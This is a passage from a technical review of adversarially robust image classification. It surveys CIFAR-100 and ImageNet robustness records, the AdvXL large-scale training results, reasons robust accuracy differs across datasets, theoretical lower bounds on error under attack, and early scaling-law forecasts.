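The benefit of larger networks depended strongly on how they were pretrained. Moving from medium to large networks raised the average score by 43% after ordinary supervised pretraining, but by only 12% after adversarial pretraining, because the medium networks in that group already did well. Adversarial pretraining was the best choice when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or changed only the last layer. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best adversarially pretrained network ranked ninth among the 80 combinations of network and loss.

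## CIFAR-100 and ImageNet records from 2018 to 2026

Far fewer robust models exist for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet at the usual L-infinity budgets. The best robust accuracy listed for CIFAR-100 is 42.66%, and recent records there, as on CIFAR-10, came mostly from added training images. On ImageNet, newer architectures and better training raised the best robust accuracy from 29% to almost 60% without added images. A much larger training run on photographs from the web then reached 71.0%.

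### CIFAR-100: the same network with more images

The main results at the 8/255 budget are:

| Year | Source | Network | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Hendrycks and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Pre-training on ImageNet | 59.23% | 28.42% |
| 2020 | Rice and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | None | 53.83% | 18.95% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 60.86% | 30.03% |
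| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra photographs | 69.15% | 36.88% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 63.56% | 34.64% |
| 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 82.45% | 44.07% |

Rice and colleagues' 18.95% is the lowest score on the leaderboard and was never a record, because ImageNet pre-training had reached 28.42% the year before. Their network was also small, with 18 layers, and its training recipe left much room for improvement. By 2022, RobustBench listed another 18-layer network at 27.67%, also trained without added images.

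Four of the rows use a WideResNet-70-16. Extra photographs raised its robust accuracy by 6.85 points. One million generated images later did worse than the photographs, so the 2020 record stood for more than two years. Longer training with 50 million images from a newer, better generator then raised accuracy 5.78 points above the result with photographs. The total gain of 12.63 points is close to the 13.55 points that the same network gained on CIFAR-10.

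Progress without added images has been slow. The best such entry, a WideResNet-34-10 from 2024, reaches 32.52%, only 2.5 points above Gowal and colleagues' much larger network from 2020.

The 2023 model by Wang, Pang and colleagues still ranked first in April 2026. MeanSparse had a higher AutoAttack score until a stronger attack lowered it. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 41.80% robust accuracy, less than a percentage point below the leader, and 83.08% clean accuracy, almost eight points above it.

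The highest published CIFAR-100 score, 44.07% under AutoAttack, is not on the leaderboard. Wu and colleagues reached it by training a large Vision Transformer, ViT-L/2, for 6,000 epochs using Wang, Pang and colleagues' generated images. Its robust accuracy is modestly higher than the WideResNet-70-16's, but its clean accuracy is more than seven points higher. The smaller ViT-B/2, trained for 2,000 epochs, practically tied with the WideResNet in robust accuracy, at 42.74%.

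Robust models are still much less accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images than ordinarily trained ones. Bunzel reports that an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 classifies 80.75% of test images correctly, compared with 72.58% for the 2023 robust version. The best ordinary classifier of any design reaches 96.08%.

### ImageNet from 2019 to 2022

RobustBench's oldest ImageNet entries are ResNet-50s, convolutional networks with about 25 million weights. In the list of downloadable models that Croce and colleagues maintain, one from 2019 has 29.22% robust accuracy at the 4/255 budget, and a 2020 model made with a fast training method has 26.24%. The best ResNet-50 on the list, from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), has 34.96%, and a version with wider layers has 38.14%. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

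The next large gain came in 2022, when *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* used a different type of network, the transformer variant XCiT, and reached 47.60% with 104 million weights. The recipe used only mild image augmentation and a single attack step, and gradually raised the perturbation budget at the start of training.

### Four changes to the network and the training

Singh, Croce and Hein tested why newer networks did better. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), they compared Vision Transformers with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows several design choices from transformers. They trained on ImageNet alone with two attack steps and made four changes:

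- **Convolutional stem.** Both kinds of network normally begin by cutting the image into separate patches and turning each patch into a list of numbers. A convolutional stem replaces this with a few small, overlapping filters that shrink the image gradually.
- **Strong initialization.** Adversarial training starts from a network that ordinary training has already made accurate on the same ImageNet images, instead of from random weights.
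- **Heavy augmentation.** The program alters the training images much more, with methods such as MixUp and CutMix.
- **Longer training.** Adversarial training lasts 300 epochs instead of 50.

The table gives robust accuracy for two small networks, each with and without the new stem. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T with stem | ViT-S | ViT-S with stem |
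|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Strong initialization | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Strong initialization helped most consistently, adding 4.5 to 9.9 points. Singh and colleagues explain that adversarial training on ImageNet is hard to start and sometimes fails completely, so it helps to begin with a network whose loss on clean images is already low. This benefit differs from the one Hendrycks and colleagues sought on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pre-training, because the initialization adds no new images. Starting from a network trained on a larger version of ImageNet brought no further gain.

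The gain from heavy augmentation depends on the initialization. Earlier researchers had found that heavy augmentation made robust training collapse, and it failed when Singh and colleagues tried it on a randomly initialized ConvNeXt. With a good initialization, it added about five points to the ConvNeXt. It barely helped the transformer within 50 epochs, but the transformer then gained more from longer training. Weight averaging, which had been necessary for CutMix to help on CIFAR-10, had little or no effect.

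The stem added only 0.9 points to the fully trained ConvNeXt and 4.1 to the transformer. It helped more against attacks not used in training. With an L2 limit of 2, the ConvNeXt's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 48.4% and the transformer's from 37.5% to 50.4%. Singh and colleagues leave the reason an open question.

Part of their advantage over the 2022 recipe could have come from using two attack steps instead of one. They tested this on the ConvNeXt with a stem after 50 epochs, where one step gave 46.4% and two gave 47.5%. A third step added 0.7 points to the fully trained version, bringing it to 50.16%. This network has 28.6 million weights, hardly more than a ResNet-50, but it scores about 15 points higher than the ResNet-50 from 2020, which reached 34.96%.

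Larger networks raised the score further. A ConvNeXt-B with 89 million weights reached 56.28% and a ConvNeXt-L with 198 million reached 57.70%.

Singh and colleagues also found that resizing the test images to 256 by 256 pixels, instead of the 224 by 224 used in training, raised a ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%. This is surprising because more pixels give the attacker more values to change. At small perturbation budgets, the higher resolution improved the network's ordinary accuracy more than it helped the attacker, but at 8/255 a resolution of 288 already did slightly worse than 224.

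All these scores depend on the smaller budget. After fine-tuning for 8/255, the budget used on CIFAR, their best ConvNeXt-B scored 33.2%.

### The 59.56% record

At about the same time, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) published *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, a large comparison of networks and training methods. Its best model held the ImageNet record until 2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a 2026 paper that reused four of the networks, reports that all four trained with three-step PGD at 4/255. Their scores, with those of two smaller relatives, show how much the choice of network mattered:

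| Network | Weights | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 55.82% |
| Swin-B | 88 million | 56.16% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 58.48% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 59.56% |

Swin is a transformer that, like a convolutional network, works on small neighborhoods first and then merges them into larger ones. Swin-B beat the plain transformer of the same size by more than six points, although training details may also have differed. Doubling the size of Swin or ConvNeXt added about three points.

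The results agree closely with Singh and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt-B for 300 epochs with three attack steps, while Singh and colleagues' version with a stem reached 56.14% in 250 epochs with two steps. The accuracies differ by 0.32 points, or 16 of the 5,000 test images. This agreement between two teams using the same type of network makes both results more credible than most single entries.

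The top of RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard had barely changed by May 2026. A Swin-L trained with a method called MIMIR ranked first with 59.68% robust accuracy, classifying six more test images correctly under attack than Liu and colleagues' model.

### AdvXL: cheap pre-training, then intensive fine-tuning

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest published ImageNet score. The largest model trained with its method, AdvXL, is a Vision Transformer with about one billion weights. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy, the latter 11.4 points above the Swin-L record.

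Adversarial training is expensive because each attack step needs its own pass through the network. AdvXL keeps most of the training cheap:

1. **Pre-training.** The network trains for a long time on small images with a weak attack. By default, the images are 112 by 112 pixels and the attack takes one step.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The network then trains briefly on images of 224 by 224 pixels with a three-step attack.

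Halving an image's width and height leaves the transformer a quarter as many patches to process. Wang, Li and colleagues tested each part of this schedule on a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet, measuring robust accuracy with 20-step PGD. Pre-training on full-size images gave 54.5%, and shrinking them to 112 pixels gave 52.5% with a quarter of the pre-training computation. Hiding three quarters of the patches at random saved as much computation but gave only 46.5%, probably because it removes more information.

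Weakening the attack in pre-training did not measurably lower robust accuracy, which was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with one, two and three steps. Three steps took twice the computation of one. Reducing the attack in fine-tuning from three steps to one had a larger effect, lowering robust accuracy to 50.6%. Without any fine-tuning, robust accuracy was only 39.3%. A network can therefore learn most of its features under a weak attack if it is later trained briefly against a strong one.

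### Learning from captions

ImageNet has too few labeled images for a much larger training set, so Wang, Li and colleagues used photographs from the web and their accompanying text. One of the collections they used, DataComp-1B, has about 1.3 billion image-text pairs.

A caption isn't one of a fixed set of classes, so the loss has to change. AdvXL uses the method of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. One network turns each image into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. In a batch of n pairs, let s_ij be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and let τ be a constant that the program learns. The loss is

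$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small when an image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when a caption matches its own image better than the other images. The attacker changes the images to raise this loss, and training adjusts the image network to lower it. The text network comes from earlier CLIP training and stays fixed. Fine-tuning on ImageNet follows.

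### What more data, size and training each added

Wang, Li and colleagues gradually increased the network size, training set size and training length. ImageNet-21K is a larger labeled collection of about 13 million images, and LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images. The fourth column shows the team's estimate of total training computation.

| Network | Images beyond ImageNet | Images processed in pre-training | Compute (10¹⁹ FLOPs) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
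|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 6.3 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
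| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 26.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

**Model size.** On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-B to ViT-L added two points, but ViT-H did no better than ViT-L at more than three times the computation. With ImageNet-21K, ViT-H beat ViT-L by 2.2 points, so the larger network benefited from its size only with more images.

Adding ImageNet-21K to the training data while keeping the number of images processed the same raised the ViT-L's score by 1.1 points. This is the only comparison in the table that isolates the effect of image variety.

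Tripling the number of images processed from the same training set added another 2.2 points. In the team's early experiments, longer training on ImageNet alone had helped little.

The largest gains are harder to attribute to individual causes. The ViT-H gained 7.7 points between its last two rows, but the training set, the length of training and the kind of supervision all changed at once. Even 5.12 billion images amount to fewer than four passes through DataComp-1B, compared with 200 passes through ImageNet in the first row. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign that robust accuracy was leveling off.

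Which network did better also depended on scale. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.2 points under the same schedule when trained on ImageNet alone, but ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points with LAION-400M added. This resembles Wu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where transformers overtook convolutional networks given enough generated images.

### The 71.0% score

For the final models, the team added a short third stage on images of 336 by 336 pixels. The ViT-H then scored 69.8% under AutoAttack and the one-billion-weight ViT-g scored 71.0%. Training the ViT-g took 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 16 times as many as the record-setting Swin-L. The team estimated that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute as the ViT-g run.

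The 71.0% score comes from running AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 validation images, as is usual on ImageNet, so about 3,550 remained correctly classified. Sampling error is roughly 1.3 points in either direction, far less than the 11.4-point lead. Larger images may explain a small part of the lead, since the score of Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L rose from 57.7% to 59.4% when tested at 336 pixels in Wang, Li and colleagues' comparison.

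The model also resisted kinds of attack it had not trained against. It scored 70.4% within an L2 limit of 2 and 46.7% within an L1 limit of 75, compared with 56.2% and 33.8% for the best earlier models trained only for L-infinity attacks.

AdvXL is missing from RobustBench's May 2026 model list, although UCSC-VLAA's code repository, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), offers the weights of both final models. The highest clean accuracy among the 30 ImageNet models Bunzel counted is 81.48%, below AdvXL's 83.9%, so his copy of the leaderboard did not include AdvXL either. The leaderboard therefore understates the best ImageNet result by more than 11 points. No AutoAttack score higher than AdvXL's appears to have been published since.

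AdvXL is the clearest case in which scale brought a large gain in robust accuracy. The same amount of computation might not help as much on CIFAR-10, because the generators behind the CIFAR records were trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifiers, whereas AdvXL added about a billion new, captioned photographs. The closest equivalent on CIFAR is the use of far fewer photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, with machine-generated labels.

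### Robustness without ImageNet labels

Later work supports the value of web-scale training. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B, without fine-tuning it on ImageNet. The model classifies an image by finding the class name whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. It reached 74.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. The best earlier robust CLIP model, an ordinary CLIP later trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, reached 42.5% under the same attack.

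The difference was larger on images unlike ImageNet's photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the new model scored 81.5% under attack and the earlier one 41.9%. Brief adversarial training on a small dataset seems to have damaged CLIP's ability to handle unfamiliar images, while training on the web collection preserved it.

It remains unclear how much of this comes from the captions and how much from the number of images. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that captions are critical. They fitted a linear map from each robust network's output to CLIP's image vectors, then attacked the combination on several datasets. The AdvXL networks stayed accurate much more often than networks trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. But the AdvXL networks had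 trained on about a thousand times as many images, and the test included no network trained on a similar number of images without text.

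## Why robust accuracy differs between CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The highest published robust accuracies are about 75% on CIFAR-10, 71% on ImageNet and 44% on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure isn't directly comparable with the other two because ImageNet's usual perturbation budget is half as large. At equal budgets, ImageNet seems to be about as hard to defend as CIFAR-100.

### One network at the same budget

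Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B at 4/255 and attacked it with several budgets. It classified 75.9% of clean images correctly, 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Each increase of 2/255 reduced accuracy by more than the previous one. If AdvXL's largest model lost as many points between 4/255 and 8/255 as this network did, its accuracy would fall from 71.0% to about 45%. This estimate is rough because a more robust network might lose less.

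Training at the larger budget recovers a little. With 25 more epochs at 8/255, a ConvNeXt-B reached 33.2%, the best of six ImageNet models that Singh and colleagues compared at that budget in 2023. An older ResNet-50 had 19.7%. They then fine-tuned the ConvNeXt-B on the two CIFAR datasets, so the same network has a score at 8/255 on all three:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust as a share of clean |
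|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 93.55% | 58.17% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 74.83% | 34.24% | 46% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,280 | 71.7% | 33.2% | 46% |

ImageNet's large lead over CIFAR-100 disappears. The comparison still isn't perfectly even, because the network did most of its training on ImageNet and an attacker can change 49 times as many values in a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture as in a CIFAR picture.

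### Robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy

Part of the difference between datasets comes from clean accuracy, because a network can't be robust on an image it misclassifies without an attack. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps 79% of its correct answers under attack (73.71 out of 93.68), and the leading CIFAR-100 model keeps 57% (42.67 out of 75.22). If the CIFAR-100 model also kept 79%, its robust accuracy would be about 59%. Lower clean accuracy accounts for between a third and a half of the 31-point difference, depending on whether one changes clean accuracy or the share of correct answers kept first. AdvXL keeps 85% on ImageNet, but the perturbation budget there is half as large.

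The ratio of robust to clean accuracy can mislead. Wu and colleagues' large Vision Transformer has higher clean and robust accuracy than the CIFAR-100 leader, but its ratio is lower, at 53%. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a ratio of 100%, because attacks can't change its predictions.

The ratio also leaves out images that the network misclassifies only because of adversarial training. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

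### Fewer images per class

Schmidt and colleagues found on SVHN that robust accuracy requires more training images than clean accuracy does. CIFAR-100 has few images per class, which is a natural explanation for its low robust accuracy.

Generated images have not narrowed the difference in robust accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which suggests that CIFAR-100's smaller number of training images per class is not the main cause. With 50 million generated images for each dataset, or about 500,000 per CIFAR-100 class, the difference for a WideResNet-70-16 grew slightly, from 27 to 28 points. This evidence is not conclusive, because the generator learned each CIFAR-100 class from only 500 photographs and its images may have lacked variety.

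In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained networks with PGD on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes with about 28,600 training images each. Accuracy under attack was 49.9 points higher on training images than on test images for CIFAR-10, but only 8.2 points higher for Restricted ImageNet. More images per class probably helped, but the attack budget there was also only about 1.3/255, which makes the task much easier.

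### More classes and closer competitors

The attacker has 9 wrong classes to choose from on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. Some of these classes are very similar to the right one. CIFAR-100's classes form 20 superclasses of five. One, listed in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), consists of maple, oak, palm, pine and willow.

Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) came closest to a controlled test of class count in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*. They chose one CIFAR-10 class, such as dog, and adversarially trained several networks on the same images with more or less detailed labels. The simplest network had two outputs, "dog" and "other". The most detailed had all ten classes, and the rest had some of the non-dog classes merged. They tested every network only on whether an attacker could make it mistake a dog for something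 else or something else for a dog, so mistaking a cat for a truck didn't count.

Over 20 random orderings of the classes, networks with two or four outputs were clearly more robust than the one with ten. Reducing the outputs from ten to six helped little. With ordinary training, more detailed labels instead gave slightly higher accuracy on the same question.

This is good evidence that adding classes can reduce robustness even when the images stay the same. The scoring ignored the extra ways to fail that come with more classes, so the harm must arise in training. One possible reason is that networks trained on more classes use capacity on distinctions that the test doesn't need. But the small change between 6 and 10 classes is no basis for predicting what happens between 10 and 100.

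Qian and colleagues also tried to exploit the effect by combining ten networks, each trained to recognize one class. At 8/255, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.2% for a single ResNet-18 to 44.4%.

Two other studies also found that networks with more classes were more vulnerable, but their tests were weaker. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) used ordinary rather than adversarial training. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) used a single-step attack and found the same result even when the total number of training images was fixed at 10,000. With a fixed total, adding classes leaves fewer images per class, so this test cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

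Networks' errors under attack also suggest that similar classes matter. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) examined adversarially trained networks on six datasets, including all three discussed here. Attacks mostly made the networks mistake images for similar classes, such as a cat for a dog. On STL-10, which has nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10, attacks almost never made them mistake a dog for a truck.

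A different kind of network shows a similar pattern on CIFAR-100. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) trained it to guarantee that small changes to an image can't move its prediction out of a small set of classes. For 78% of the images with such a guarantee, the whole set lay within one superclass, although the training didn't use the superclasses. This figure may include sets with only one class, which always lie within one superclass.

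In Tian and colleagues' results, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network averages 66% accuracy under attack on the four vehicle classes and 43% on the six animal classes. All ten classes have the same number of training images, so the number of images can't explain the difference. A plausible cause is that the animal classes are more similar to each other, but animals may also vary more in pose and shape. It is a reasonable conjecture that similar classes also lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

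### Distance between classes

If some images of different classes are too close together, no classifier can separate them under attack. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between CIFAR-10 images in the L-infinity norm, which is the largest difference in any single color value. The two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, or about 54 color levels. The closest test and training images with different labels are about 56 levels apart.

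An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels can make two images identical only if they are at most 16 levels apart. After such an attack, a CIFAR-10 training image is within 8 levels of its original and at least 46 levels from every training image of another class. A classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest training image would therefore label every attacked training image correctly. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier makes no errors under any change smaller than r.

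On Restricted ImageNet, the smallest distance between training images with different labels was about 46 levels, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images. CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet were not measured. Splitting Restricted ImageNet's nine broad classes into finer ones could reduce this distance but not increase it, because some pairs that shared a label would then have different ones.

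They also showed that an ordinary network design can represent a robust solution. A WideResNet-40-10 trained with the CIFAR-10 test images included classified 99.99% of them correctly under attack. PGD training of the same design without the test images gave only 43.5% accuracy on them under attack.

Separation by itself is weak evidence that such a solution can be learned. When Yang and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labeled training images was still about 32 levels, twice what the argument requires. So a perfectly robust classifier of the training images exists even when the labels are random and no method could predict them on new images. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that, for linear classifiers, robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning even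 when the classes are well separated.

Pixel distance also does a poor job of predicting which classes are hard to defend. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, report the average L2 distance from each class's images to the nearest image of another class. The table sets these distances beside Tian and colleagues' accuracies under PGD:

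| CIFAR-10 class | Average distance to the nearest other class | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 10.84 | 71.6% |
| Truck | 10.91 | 66.8% |
| Airplane | 8.96 | 63.8% |
| Ship | 9.23 | 63.1% |
| Horse | 10.05 | 59.5% |
| Frog | 8.72 | 57.4% |
| Bird | 8.48 | 39.1% |
| Dog | 10.04 | 38.6% |
| Deer | 8.22 | 36.7% |
| Cat | 9.93 | 25.3% |

Cats and dogs are farther from other classes than airplanes and ships are, but the network is much less robust on them. The correlation between the columns is only 0.38. Similarity in what the pictures show seems to matter more than closeness in pixel values.

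### The lowest possible error under attack

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to calculate the lowest error any classifier could have under attack on a given set of images with two classes.

Suppose an image is a single number, and there are two equally likely images: a cat with the value 100 and a horse with the value 112. An attacker who can change a value by up to 8 can turn either image into 106. Any label the classifier gives to 106 is wrong for one of them, so its error under attack is at least 50%. If the horse has the value 130 instead, the attacker can move the cat anywhere from 92 to 108 and the horse anywhere from 122 to 138. These ranges don't overlap, so a classifier that divides them at 115 makes no errors.

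With more images, one pairs cats with horses that the attacker can make identical to them, using each image at most once. Every pair forces at least one error. If there are n images in each class and at most M such pairs, then

$$\text{lowest possible error} = \frac{M}{2n}$$

For example, with a second cat at 104 and a second horse at 140, both cats conflict with the horse at 112. That horse can belong to only one pair, so M is 1, n is 2 and the lowest error is 25%. A classifier reaches this error by labeling everything below 120 as a cat, which misclassifies the horse at 112.

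Pairing the cats with the horses is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the lowest average penalty. Here the penalty is 0 if the attacker can make the two images in a pair identical and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average penalty, the lowest error is (1 − C)/2. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier always achieves this error, so the bound can't be improved.

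For a sample of 2,000 cat and 2,000 horse images from CIFAR-10's training set, the lowest possible error under L-infinity perturbations stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, or 51 of 255 pixel levels.

With three or more classes, pairs aren't always enough. Take a cat, a horse and a dog, all equally likely. If the attacker can make any two of them identical but never all three, a classifier that guesses between the two possible labels is right half the time. If the attacker can turn all three into the same picture, it can be right only a third of the time. Dai and colleagues handle such cases with a linear program. Let p_v be the share of image v in the dataset and q_v the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under attack. The highest possible robust accuracy is

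$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \ \text{ for every } e$$

where each e is a set of images from different classes that the attacker can turn into one picture. There are far too many such sets to list for ten classes, so Dai and colleagues used only small ones to get a lower bound on the error. At an L2 budget of 3, six times the usual one, CIFAR-10's training set had 3 million sets of three images and 10 million sets of four. Including them didn't raise the bound above the one from pairs alone.

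At L2 budgets of 1 and 2, the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10 is zero, while the best networks with proven robustness had errors of 60% and 80%. The lowest possible error is also zero at the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255, because any change within that budget has an L2 length of at most about 1.74. Overlap between the known images therefore can't explain why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stops around 75%. Dai and colleagues calculated bounds for CIFAR-100 only for the L2 norm and the training set, and calculated none for ImageNet.

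With a large perturbation budget, adversarial training can fail to fit even the training images. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES on 3,000 pictures of airplanes, birds and ships had a training error of about 0.6, where guessing would give 0.67. The lowest possible error at that budget was close to zero. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested, an L2 limit of 1. The gap between the actual and lowest possible error was larger than earlier work had found with two classes. A suggested explanation is that robust training has more trouble fitting data with more classes.

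### Wrong and ambiguous labels

If the same picture appears twice with different labels, every classifier must get one copy wrong, even without an attack. Yang and colleagues found three such pictures in Restricted ImageNet, each labeled once as a cat and once as a dog. Three unavoidable errors among 257,748 training images are negligible, but searching for such duplicates can't detect a wrong label on a picture that appears only once.

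Wrong test labels also lower the scores of ordinary classifiers, so those scores limit how much of the difference in robust accuracy the labels can explain. The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. Unpredictable test labels can therefore account for only about 4 points on CIFAR-100, far less than the 31-point gap between the leading robust models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

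One conjecture is that ambiguous images reduce accuracy more under attack than without one. An ImageNet photograph can show objects from several classes but has only one correct label, and a small change may be enough to change the prediction from one object to another. Uesato and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with mislabeled extra images suggests that wrong training labels have a modest effect.

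### The cost of training

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images, all the same size, so computation can't explain the difference in robust accuracy between them. Computation does limit ImageNet models. Those in Singh and colleagues' comparison were trained with one to three attack steps, while Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe uses ten.

Controlled tests by Singh and colleagues suggest that more attack steps and training epochs alone would bring only small gains. For a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, going from 50 to 250 epochs added 1.8 points of robust accuracy at 4/255, and a third attack step added 0.1. A ViT-B with a stem gained about two points from the longer training. AdvXL's much larger gain also required bigger networks and far more photographs. Computing budgets also limit which designs researchers can compare, and Singh and colleagues left out Swin and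 XCiT for this reason.

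## 2022 to 2024: forecasts from scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss or accuracy from its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Between 2022 and 2024, three teams fitted scaling laws to adversarially trained image classifiers. The most detailed one predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% even with perfect generated images, and several points lower with the generators available in 2024.

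### An early extrapolation

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one general formula for curves of this kind. A plain power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Their formula joins several such lines with smooth bends, called breaks, and adds a constant. With a single break, it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,\big(1 + (x/d)^{1/f}\big)^{-c f}$$

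Here x is the quantity that grows, such as network size, and y is the error. The break has a position d, a sharpness f and a change of slope c, and each further break adds another factor of the same form. Without breaks, the formula reduces to y = a + bx^(−c₀). The constant a is the error that would remain however large x grew.

In one of many tests, Caballero and colleagues applied the curve to adversarial training. They used published ImageNet results by Xie and Yuille, who had trained networks of different sizes against 30-step PGD and then attacked them with 20-step PGD. Fitted to the smaller networks, with the computation of one forward pass as x, the curve accurately predicted the error of larger networks left out of the fit.

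This test applied the formula to existing networks and varied only their size, so it gives little guidance on how far the error could fall with more data. Caballero and colleagues also found tasks on which their extrapolations failed, and they suspect that in those cases a break lay near or beyond the largest fitted point. Every forecast of robust accuracy carries the same risk, because no fit can include a break that starts outside its data.

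### A power law with no limit in it

The first forecast for CIFAR-10 came from Debenedetti and colleagues, who used the 320 networks they had trained to compare ingredients. They divided the range of training computation into 19 equal bins, took the most robust network in each, and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

The fit has an R² of 0.76, so it accounts for about three quarters of the variation between the bins. The constant depends on the unit of computation. The unit seems to be trillions of FLOPs, because the formula then gives about 61% for the largest runs, close to the best score the team measured.

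Accuracy grows as computation raised to the power 0.01, so ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which turns 60% into 61.4%. Electricity use grows with an exponent of 0.95, so the same step uses about nine times as much electricity. Getting from 60% to 70% would take (70/60)^100, or about 5 million, times the computation.

That last number is very uncertain because the published exponent has only one significant digit. With an exponent of 0.015, the same ten points would take about 29,000 times as much computation, and with 0.005 they would take more than 10 trillion times as much.

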